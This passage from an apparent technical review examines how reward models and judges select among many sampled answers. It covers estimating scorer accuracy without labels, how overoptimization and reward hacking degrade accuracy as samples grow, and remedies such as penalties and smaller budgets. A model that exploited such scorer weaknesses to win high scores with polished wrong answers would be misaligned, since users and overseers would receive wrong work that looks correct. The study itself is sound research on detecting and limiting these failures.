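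Yano and colleagues' stopping rule relies on another assumption, that the higher-scoring of two groups of answers is the correct one. For problems with short final answers, a weaker assumption is enough to show that a scorer is noisy. If true quality means only that the final answer is correct, all solutions with the same final answer have equal quality, so any differences between their scores are error. A team can group 32 solutions to a numerical problem by their final answers and measure the variance in scores within the groups. If the variance within groups is 40% of the total, at least that share is error. The actual share could be much higher, because the scorer may give the same undeserved advantage to every solution that ends in a particular wrong number.

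## What several scorers can reveal about each other without labels

Without outside information, we can't tell how much of the spread in one scorer's scores comes from differences in answer quality and how much comes from the scorer's errors. Other scorers can provide some of that information. Two scorers that are usually right will often agree. With three or more, the rates of agreement can be enough to calculate each scorer's accuracy without labels, provided that the scorers make errors independently and most of them are better than chance.

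### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that scorers A, B and C accept or reject each one. A is correct 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one scorer does not change the chance of a mistake by another, whether the answers are right or wrong. A and B agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

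Each scorer accepts half of the answers, so if an acceptance counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, the covariance of two scorers is the share of answers they agree on minus the share they disagree on. This equals (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1), where a_i and a_j are their accuracies.

| Pair | Agreement | Covariance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
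| B and C | 62% | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

Without labels, we know the covariances but not the products behind them. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the remaining one cancels the factors for B and C:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 = 2 × 0.9 − 1

A is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Two scorers would not be enough, because a covariance of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but would also fit if both scorers were about 85% accurate.

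Scorers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same covariances as scorers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because reversing every verdict doesn't change how often the scorers agree. The assumption that most scorers are better than chance rules out the lower accuracies.

### From Dawid and Skene to unbalanced answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each rater makes errors without known labels. The procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, commonly the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats. The fit to the data never gets worse, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

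*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) takes a more direct approach, using the covariances to rank classifiers by accuracy. In simulations with 100 independent classifiers and 600 unlabelled examples, the classifier ranked first was the best at least 80% of the time. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the method to estimate the accuracies themselves, including when right and wrong answers are not equally common.

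That extension matters for best-of-n, where most candidates for a hard question are wrong. Let b be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and let π be a scorer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The covariance of scorers i and j is then

(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

If 20% of the answers are right, b is −0.6 and every covariance is 64% of what it would be if half were right. Someone who assumed an even split would estimate A's accuracy as 82% instead of 90%.

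Jaffe and colleagues find b by also looking at three scorers at a time. For each answer, they multiply the three scorers' deviations from their own averages, then average this product over all answers. Its expected value is

T_ijk = −2b(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(2π_k − 1)

Comparing T with the pairwise covariances gives b. Each scorer's average verdict then lets us split its balanced accuracy into t, the rate at which it accepts right answers, and f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Iyengar measures both rates with a labelled pilot.

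The estimates need a lot of answers. With 100 answers to one question, the variance formula of Parisi and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about ±0.19 for the covariance of 0.24 between B and C. Pooling many questions shrinks the margin, but scorers may all be lenient on some questions and strict on others, which violates the independence assumption. If a question has no right answers at all, independent scorers have zero covariance, so the method cannot compare them.

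### When two scorers share an error

If B and C in the balanced example kept the same accuracies but tended to make mistakes on the same answers, they would both be wrong on 11% of answers instead of 6%. Their agreement would rise from 62% to 72% and their covariance from 0.24 to 0.44, which would change the estimates as follows.

| Scorer | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared error |
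|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 77% |

The calculation treats the extra agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate, and A looks worse because it disagrees with them. A team that kept only the top-ranked scorer would choose B, which makes twice as many mistakes as A.

The three covariances can't reveal the problem, because three accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth scorer provides a check. Suppose D is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors, so its covariances with A, B and C are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The value of 2a − 1 for A is then 0.8 when calculated with B and D or with C and D, but 0.59 when calculated with B and C. The three results would be equal if all the errors were independent, so some of the errors must be dependent.

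Parisi and colleagues analysed a more extreme case, in which a group of classifiers follows a target other than the truth. They call the group a cartel and imagine it as malicious, but reward models that all favor long answers would have the same effect. When the group's target is unrelated to the truth, the covariances contain two separate patterns, one from the group and one from the other classifiers, and the method follows the stronger one. In their simulations, it still worked almost perfectly when 20% of the classifiers belonged to the group, but every method failed once the group was too large.

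A minority of scorers can dominate. With balanced classes, the strength of each pattern is the sum of (2a − 1)² over its members, where a is how often a member matches its own target. Seven scorers that are right 70% of the time contribute 7 × 0.4² = 1.12. Three scorers that follow answer length 90% of the time contribute 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. The method would give all the weight to the three scorers that follow length, while a plain average would still use the other seven.

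### How FUSE handles dependent scorers

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, adapted this approach to reward models and LLM judges, whose errors are rarely independent. FUSE can estimate the scorers' accuracies separately for every question, which suits scorers that are good at algebra but bad at chemistry, for example. Given many answers to a question and a score from each scorer for each answer, it works as follows:

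1. Choose a threshold for each scorer that turns its scores into acceptances and rejections. Adjust the thresholds until the verdicts look as independent as possible by a check that needs no labels.
2. Apply the formulas of Jaffe and colleagues to the verdicts to estimate b, t and f. Drop any scorer whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half.
3. For every group of three scorers, calculate the probability that each answer is right, given their verdicts. Average these probabilities over all groups.
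4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts these probable labels from the original scores, and return the answer it rates most likely to be right.

The check in step 1 uses the ratio of T_ijk to the covariance of scorers i and j. With independent errors, this ratio is −2b(2π_k − 1), which depends on scorer k but not on the other two. In the example, where 20% of answers are right, the ratio for D should be 0.6 whichever pair we combine with D. If B and C share the error described above, the ratio is still 0.6 for A and B and for A and C, but it drops to 0.26 for B and C. FUSE measures how much these ratios vary and looks for thresholds that make the variation small.

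Small variation in the ratios does not prove that the errors are independent, although large variation does prove that they are dependent. If half of the answers are right and mistakes are equally common on right and wrong answers, T is zero for every group of three, so all the ratios are zero. The error shared by B and C would then pass this check, but comparing the pairwise covariances would reveal it. Adjusting the thresholds could therefore hide some dependence instead of removing it.

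Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. When 20% of answers are right, an answer that A, B and C all accept has a 95% probability of being right, and one that only A accepts has a 19% probability. With 33 scorers, there are 5,456 groups of three. Averaging over small groups limits the effect of shared errors, which multiplying the evidence from all 33 scorers at once would count many times.

The regression in step 4 gives each answer a weight of 2p − 1, where p is the averaged probability, so answers with p near one half have almost no influence. Because the regression uses the original scores, it can recover distinctions that the thresholds removed.

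### FUSE, Weaver and simpler methods

The main competing method in these tests was Weaver, the combined score that Iyengar used. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) and the full paper, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), both say that it needs no labelled data. But Lee and colleagues class it as partly supervised, because it uses some labelled questions to estimate how often answers are right, set thresholds and drop bad scorers. They gave it labels for 5% of the questions, which on MATH-500 meant 25 questions and 2,500 labelled answers.

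The table shows the percentage of selected answers that are correct. The first ten rows use 100 answers per question from two Llama models, with up to 33 scorers. The last two rows use 50 answers per question. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. The IMO Shortlist questions are modified versions of problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Questions and generator | Random pick | Majority vote | Plain average of scores | Weaver | FUSE |
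|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 70B | 42.9 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, 70B | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| MATH-500, 70B | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| MMLU, 70B | 82.6 | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| MMLU Pro, 70B | 69.9 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| GPQA, 8B | 28.3 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 28.3 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 49.9 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 83.9 |
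| MMLU, 8B | 64.1 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MMLU Pro, 8B | 46.6 | 56.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 69.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | not reported | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| IMO Shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

Over the ten Llama settings, FUSE averaged 73.1%, Weaver 73.0%, the plain average 69.0% and majority voting 59.9%. FUSE and Weaver each won five of the ten, so FUSE matched Weaver without the labels Weaver uses. Labels still helped in mathematics, where a simple logistic regression trained on the same labelled 5% beat both FUSE and Weaver, reaching 96.2% and 88.0% on the two MATH-500 settings.

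Labels from the wrong task were much less useful. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from all five benchmarks but gave Weaver labels from GPQA alone. With answers from the 8B model, Weaver selected the right answer 58.4% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE.

The IMO Shortlist is the one setting where FUSE did not beat the plain average. Its nine scorers were about equally accurate, only slightly better than chance, and nearly independent, so equal weights were already close to ideal. Weighting helps when some scorers are much better than others.

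FUSE seems to work because it handles dependence between scorers. The unmodified method of Jaffe and colleagues did worse than a plain average in 7 of the 10 Llama settings, and Dawid and Skene's procedure did worse in all ten. Independence was never plausible here, because the 33 scorers include three versions of one process reward model that differ only in whether they use the average, highest or lowest of its scores for a solution's steps. Agreement among such scorers is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is in an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random seeds.

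On Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE achieved only about 5% of the possible gain over a random pick. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one correct sampled answer, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. Excluding the other questions required labels. In deployment, a system cannot tell which questions have no correct sampled answer, and any agreement among scorers on those questions comes from shared errors. FUSE also requires running every scorer on every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduce this computation for Weaver by training a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score.

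### Disagreement between two language models

With only two models, it is impossible to calculate how accurate each one is, but their disagreement may still be a useful warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second language model read an answer and measure how unlikely it finds the words. Their main signal is the second model's perplexity on the answer:

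exp(−average of log p(word))

Here p(word) is the probability the second model gives to each word, or part of a word, after reading everything before it. If it gives the three words of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.6. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity is 7.4. The second model doesn't have to write anything, so calculating perplexity takes little compute.

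They tested whether the signal separates wrong answers from right ones, using pairs of small models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perplexity averaged an AUC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The next table compares several signals on the pairs whose two models differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, used here with supporting text.

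| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Second model's perplexity on the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Variation among ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

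Having the second model solve the problem itself was by far the best signal on GSM8K, though it takes more computation. On MMLU, the second model didn't have to be stronger than the first. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on answers from OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from a different developer, had an AUC of 0.90. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident errors.

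These tests use one answer per question, so part of the signal may come from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. That would not help best-of-n, as Landesberg's comparison of overall and within-prompt correlations showed. Perplexity also penalizes unusual wording, which could count against a correct candidate.

The signal can fail when the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions had an AUC of only 0.42, so it was slightly more likely to favor a wrong answer than a right one. The two models' accuracies were only one percentage point apart. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.85.

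### An error that every scorer shares

More scorers help only if at least some of them make different mistakes. Suppose four scorers, A, B, C and D, all judge whether an answer looks convincing, and are right about this 90%, 80%, 70% and 75% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that whether an answer looks convincing matches whether it is correct only 60% of the time. A's verdict is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. The figures for B, C and D are 56%, 54% and 55%.

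The covariances are the same as if the four scorers were judging correctness, so the formulas still return 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%, and neither check for dependence detects a problem. As in Jiang and colleagues' example with a single scorer, the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however many answers or scorers there are. Fifty labelled answers to different questions would be enough to tell an accuracy of 58% from one of 90%.

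## How often reward models fail as samples are added

Labels cost money, so the case for a pilot depends partly on how often scorers fail. Two papers shaped early expectations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that selecting more strongly for a reward model's score first raises true quality and then lowers it, while the score keeps rising. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of sampled answers per problem grew into the thousands, while the accuracy of the selected answers levelled off.

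These results showed that adding samples can stop helping or do harm, but not how often this happens. Later studies scored the same answers with many reward models, which makes it possible to count how many fail.

### Thirteen reward models on public answer pools

Gui and colleagues used the answer pools from PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The pools cover five tasks: mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro), programming (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each task has about 510 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers come from Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen reward models with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and task.

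In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were on average at least as accurate as all 32. The six exceptions were all in programming.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of the top four, relative to all 32 | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
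| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Failures occurred in only 9% of combinations overall, but they affected almost half of the reward models on programming. The six models that failed include the largest in the study, so size did not prevent failure. The losses for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B could be chance, because their gains from a smaller budget were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. The gains for the other four remained significant.

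Only Eurus-RM-7B showed the classic pattern of accuracy rising and then reliably falling. Its accuracy peaked at two samples and dropped 5.9 points by 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-4-340B lowered accuracy from the second sample on. With these models, a random pick was better than best-of-n at any number of samples, so the problem was the scorer rather than the sample count.

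To check the method, Gui and colleagues also tested a rule that prefers longer answers. The rule's top four answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside programming.

The count of six also depends on which generators wrote the programs, and a different mix could have raised or lowered it. Eurus-RM-7B lost 17.8 points between its best n and n = 32 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, but 1.1 points on programs by Llama-3-8B. Results for the other five reward models also varied by generator. Each model's top four answers were better than average for some generators and worse than average for others.

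The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to parse without errors, and slightly more likely to define the requested function and describe what it does. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text outside the code and 13 points less likely to contain examples or tests. This suggests that the reward models favored good presentation, but it is only a correlation, and all six models scored the same set of programs.

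### Rank accuracy against the upper tail

All six failing reward models had a rank accuracy below 54%, at best slightly better than guessing. The best number of samples for each fits the rule from the section on the upper tail that a second sample helps only if rank accuracy is above 50%. The two models above 50% did best with two samples, and the four below 50% did best with one.

This is why ordinary rank accuracy predicted the harmful cases almost as well as the tail measure, with an AUC of 0.972 against 0.983. Average precision, which is higher when a measure ranks the harmful cases first, was 0.747 for rank accuracy, 0.825 for the tail measure and 0.069 for random warnings. The difference between the two measures was again within sampling error. Neither predicted well how much a smaller budget would gain, with Spearman correlations of 0.258 and 0.254.

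The view that only the highest scores matter is distinctive in predicting that some scorers should rank answers well overall and still select badly. Gui and colleagues produced such a scorer in a simulation, but none appeared in the public pools. For budgets of up to 32 samples, a team that rejected every scorer with a rank accuracy near 50% on its own task would have avoided the same failures, though it would still have needed labelled answers from that task to measure rank accuracy.

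The result does not settle the dispute for larger samples, because pools of 32 answers reveal little about the top 0.1% of scores. Testing the distinctive prediction requires hundreds or thousands of answers per prompt.

### What the reward model reads

Gui and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sample 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and the answer in the normal way, accuracy did not reliably decline in any of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset. In several, accuracy peaked at 12 to 24 samples, but it then fell by at most 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from a plateau.

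One clear failure appeared when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question. On MATH-500, its performance peaked at 4 samples and had fallen 6.0 points by 256. Two further inputs, used with the same answers, tested whether a reward model overoptimizes when it cannot see the question. One replaced the question with the text "[Question omitted]", and the other replaced it with the question from a different problem.

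| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Top 1% of answers, relative to average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

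The failure disappeared with the placeholder, which hides the question as completely as the answer-only input does. The answer-only input also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas the other three inputs presented it as the assistant's reply. This change of role may have caused the failure, so the experiment does not show that missing information did. The failure was not a simple preference for length, since the top-scoring answers in the answer-only condition were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

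The controls show that a pilot has to use exactly the same input format as the final system, because a change of template alone may ruin a scorer. They do not show that Tulu-3 8B fails in normal use, or that leaving out the question is always harmful. On GSM8K, the answer-only input lowered the model's rank accuracy to 56.9% but caused no reliable decline as samples were added.

These results favor the tail measure somewhat more than those from the public pools do. Rank accuracy was similar when the reward model was given only the answer (58.1%) and when it was given the wrong question (61.3%), but the top 1% of answers were worse than average with the answer-only input and better than average with the wrong question. Only the answer-only input led to a reliable decline.

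### Up to 8,192 samples

The best evidence for much larger budgets comes from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Yano and colleagues used newer reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. For each budget, they simulated best-of-n 1,000 times by drawing from these answers. The table gives the accuracy for four reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2.

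| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% |

Average accuracy rose with every doubling of the number of samples for all four, so there was no sign of the decline that overoptimization would cause. The gains were small, so this only slightly changes the earlier picture of a plateau. Using 256 times as many samples raised accuracy by 2.8 to 6.0 points, or less than one point per doubling, which is a poor return for most uses.

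Scores met the theoretical condition for overoptimization in 71% of cases, so the condition may often be met without a decline ever following. In other cases, the decline may come only after 8,192 samples.

Yano and colleagues also report separate averages for the cases they classify as reward hacking. With the 8B Skywork model, accuracy in these cases was about 16% up to 512 samples, then fell to 4.9% at 8,192. Part of this drop may occur because the pool of samples is finite.

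A draw of 8,192 answers out of 10,000 without replacement includes the pool's highest-scoring answer 82% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it. The result for a single problem therefore depends mostly on whether that one answer is right. Suppose that selection accuracy has levelled off, so that the highest-scoring answers to a problem are right equally often at every large n. Among problems whose top answer happened to be wrong, average accuracy will still fall in proportion to 1 − n/10,000, even though newly generated answers to the same problems would show no decline. The next table compares this prediction with the accuracy of two of the groups, both as a percentage of each group's average accuracy from 32 to 512 samples.

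| Sample budget n | Predicted from grouping alone | Skywork 1.7B | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 2,048 | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 4,096 | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| 8,192 | 18% | 23% | 30% |

The match is close. If the classification depended on how each curve ended, most of the decline in these two groups could be an artifact. The group for the Llama reward model had already fallen from 19.0% to 17.4% by 512 samples, a little more than grouping would explain. Averages over all cases avoid this artifact, so they are better evidence about what extra samples do. But they can still hide real harm on some problems if the gains on others are larger.

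The same data allow a rough test of whether rank accuracy is a useful guide at large budgets. If the scores were normally distributed, the means and variances that Yano and colleagues report would imply rank accuracies of 76% to 90% for the 8B Skywork model on three datasets, and 72% to 84% for the Llama model. Skywork, the better ranker, gained more from extra samples. The implied accuracies for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the overoptimization-prone model from their early-stopping test, are 67% to 81%. These are well above chance but lower on all three datasets than those of the four models in the accuracy table. Rank accuracy seems to be a good guide for choosing a scorer, even for large n. It is less useful for deciding how many samples to draw, since a scorer that orders two thirds or more of pairs correctly can still select worse answers as samples are added.

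### Why some studies report steep declines

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports much worse results. The researchers sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with a 2023 reward model from the OpenAssistant project. As they added samples, accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from many fields, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

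The choice of reward model explains part of the difference. Testing a remedy for overoptimization requires cases where overoptimization occurs, and the researchers describe this reward model as a strong baseline for demonstrating the problem. Yano and colleagues likewise featured RAMO in their main test of early stopping because it declined so often. Such tests show how bad a failure can be, but they overstate how often a typical reward model fails.

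The generator may matter too. *From Curiosity to Caution* also found a decline on GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Gui and colleagues tested the same reward model on GSM8K with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found no reliable decline up to 256 samples. The two studies also used different maximum budgets and prompts, but their differing results make it hard to call a reward model safe or unsafe in general.

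All these scorers are also fairly old. The public pools use reward models from 2024 or earlier, and the Skywork models date from 2025. Kwok and colleagues tested a newer kind of scorer on attempts by GPT-5.5, but used only five candidates per task, too few to reveal a decline at large n. Stronger scorers should make fewer errors, but stronger generators write more convincing wrong answers, as Iyengar found with programs, so the failure rate may not have fallen.

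### Pessimistic selection

Some researchers would rather change the rule for selecting answers than diagnose each reward model. If a rule limited the harm from scoring errors, a team could draw many samples without knowing whether its reward model was unreliable.

One kind of rule is pessimistic: it trusts a high score less when the scorer is likely to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this idea to the whole distribution of returned answers. A short calculation shows why this can help. Let w be the ratio between the chance that a rule returns an answer and the chance that the language model writes it. For best-of-n, an answer at quantile u has w = n · u^(n−1), and the average of w² over the model's answers is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

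expected error of the selected score ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average squared error)

Suppose scores and quality both run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.01, so a typical score is off by 0.1. The bound on the error of the selected score is then 0.21 for 8 samples and 0.57 for 64. At 200 samples the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, so it no longer guarantees anything.

This is a bound on what can happen in the worst case, not a forecast. With an average squared error of 0.01, 1% of the model's answers could be worthless but have perfect scores, and a sample of 200 answers would include at least one of them 87% of the time. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that the worst-case loss of best-of-n grows with the square root of n times the average squared error, until it reaches its maximum. They note that Huang and colleagues had already proved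 this for rules that return a single answer.

Huang and colleagues limit the average of w² through a penalty called chi-squared regularization. If a rule keeps this average at or below 4, the bound in the example stays at 0.2 however many samples the model draws. But under that limit, the rule can depart no further from the model's own distribution than best-of-7 does. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with Huang and colleagues' paper, reports that accuracy under the rule did not fall as samples were added. For most combinations of language model and reward model, however, the rule struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

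*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. A reward model converts text into internal features before it outputs a score. The researchers train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features. Its training data are answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions, with no labels. The predictor should do well on ordinary answers and badly on unusual ones, for which the reward model's score is also less reliable. The rule then returns the answer with the highest value of

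r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward score, T is the vector of features, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as scoring the answer.

The next table gives the highest accuracy at any budget, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Select by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
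| Reward score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although the predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions. The penalty did not fully prevent the decline. Even on GSM8K, where the paper describes accuracy as rising with every increase in n, the table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

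The last row shows that on the two harder benchmarks, it was best to ignore the reward score completely and return the most familiar-looking answer. A familiar-looking answer can still be wrong, and the predictor's measure of familiarity partly reflected whether an answer used the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty is useful when wrong answers tend to be badly formatted, but it would help less against the polished wrong programs that reward models scored highly on MBPP+.

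Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as small ones but gave lower accuracy at 512 samples (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers think this is because the larger predictors also reproduced the features of unusual answers too well. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.2% to at most 74.9%.

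On GSM8K, the penalty's weight did not need precise tuning. Accuracy at 512 samples was 80.2% with a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the standard combination was 11 points worse than the penalty alone, and finding this out would have required labels.

### Softer selection and smaller budgets

A simpler way to limit the damage is to select less strongly. Gui and colleagues compared two rules that do this on the public pools. The first uses the smaller budget that their labelled audit recommends when the highest scores are bad. The second, a softened best-of-n, considers all 32 answers and returns each with probability proportional to exp(λ · u), where u is the quantile of its score within the pool. It picks at random when λ = 0 and returns the top-scoring answer about 87% of the time when λ = 64. They chose both the budget and λ on one half of the prompts and tested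 the two rules on the other half.

| Gain over best-of-32, in percentage points | All 65 combinations | The six bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget where labels call for it | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 9.24 |
| Softened selection | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) | 9.16 |

The two rules give similar results because they are almost the same. Best-of-n weights an answer at quantile u by u^(n−1), which for u near 1 is close to exp(−(n − 1)(1 − u)). Apart from a constant factor, this is exp(λ · u) with λ = n − 1, so softened selection with λ = 7 behaves much like best-of-8. Best-of-8 is more practical because the model doesn't need to write the other 24 answers.

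Six combinations gained an average of 9.24 points from the smaller budget, which contributes 0.85 points to the average over all 65. The smaller budget therefore gained almost nothing on the other 59, consistent with the audit's design. The same calculation for softened selection implies a loss of about 0.2 points on those 59. Selecting less strongly everywhere slightly reduces accuracy where the scorer is good, which was most of the time.

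Both rules also relied on labels, so their gains do not show that a safer rule removes the need for diagnosis. For the four reward models whose best n was 1, the remedy amounted to ignoring their scores. Without labels, there would be no way to tell that this was right for Starling-RM-7B on programming but wrong for other reward models on the same task.

Yano and colleagues' stopping rule limits the number of samples without needing labels. With a maximum of 8,192 samples, it cut the number used by 21% to 32% for the four reward models in the accuracy table and changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. It is a good way to save compute, but it had little effect on accuracy because three of the four models were hardly more accurate with fewer samples.

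### Combining scores with answer frequency

Di and colleagues' Best-of-Majority rule combines majority voting, which uses no scores, with best-of-n, which ignores how often each answer occurs. It groups solutions by final answer, discards every answer that makes up less than a chosen share of the samples, and returns the remaining answer whose solutions have the highest average score. The rule can also return several answers, but only the single-answer case matters here.

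The reason for discarding rare answers is that a reward model can badly overrate them and still be accurate on average. Each answer contributes its squared error multiplied by its share of the samples to the average squared error. If that average is 0.01, an answer that makes up 10% of the samples can have a squared error of at most 0.1, or an error of about 0.32. An answer that makes up 1% or less can have an error of 1, the largest possible.

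Di and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold and enough samples, the worst-case loss does not grow as more are added. This loss depends on the scorer's error for the right answer and on the average squared error divided by the right answer's share of the samples. No rule can improve on this worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Majority voting has a different worst case, in which a wrong answer is more common than the right one and adding samples makes that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

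They tested the rule with 500 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, scored by AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics.

| Minimum share of the samples | Minimum number out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-n) | 1 | 83.6% |
| 0.3% | 2 | 86.0% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 86.8% |
| 0.7% | 4 | 86.6% |
| 1.1% | 6 | 86.6% |
| 1.5% | 8 | 87.4% |
| Majority voting | – | 86.4% |

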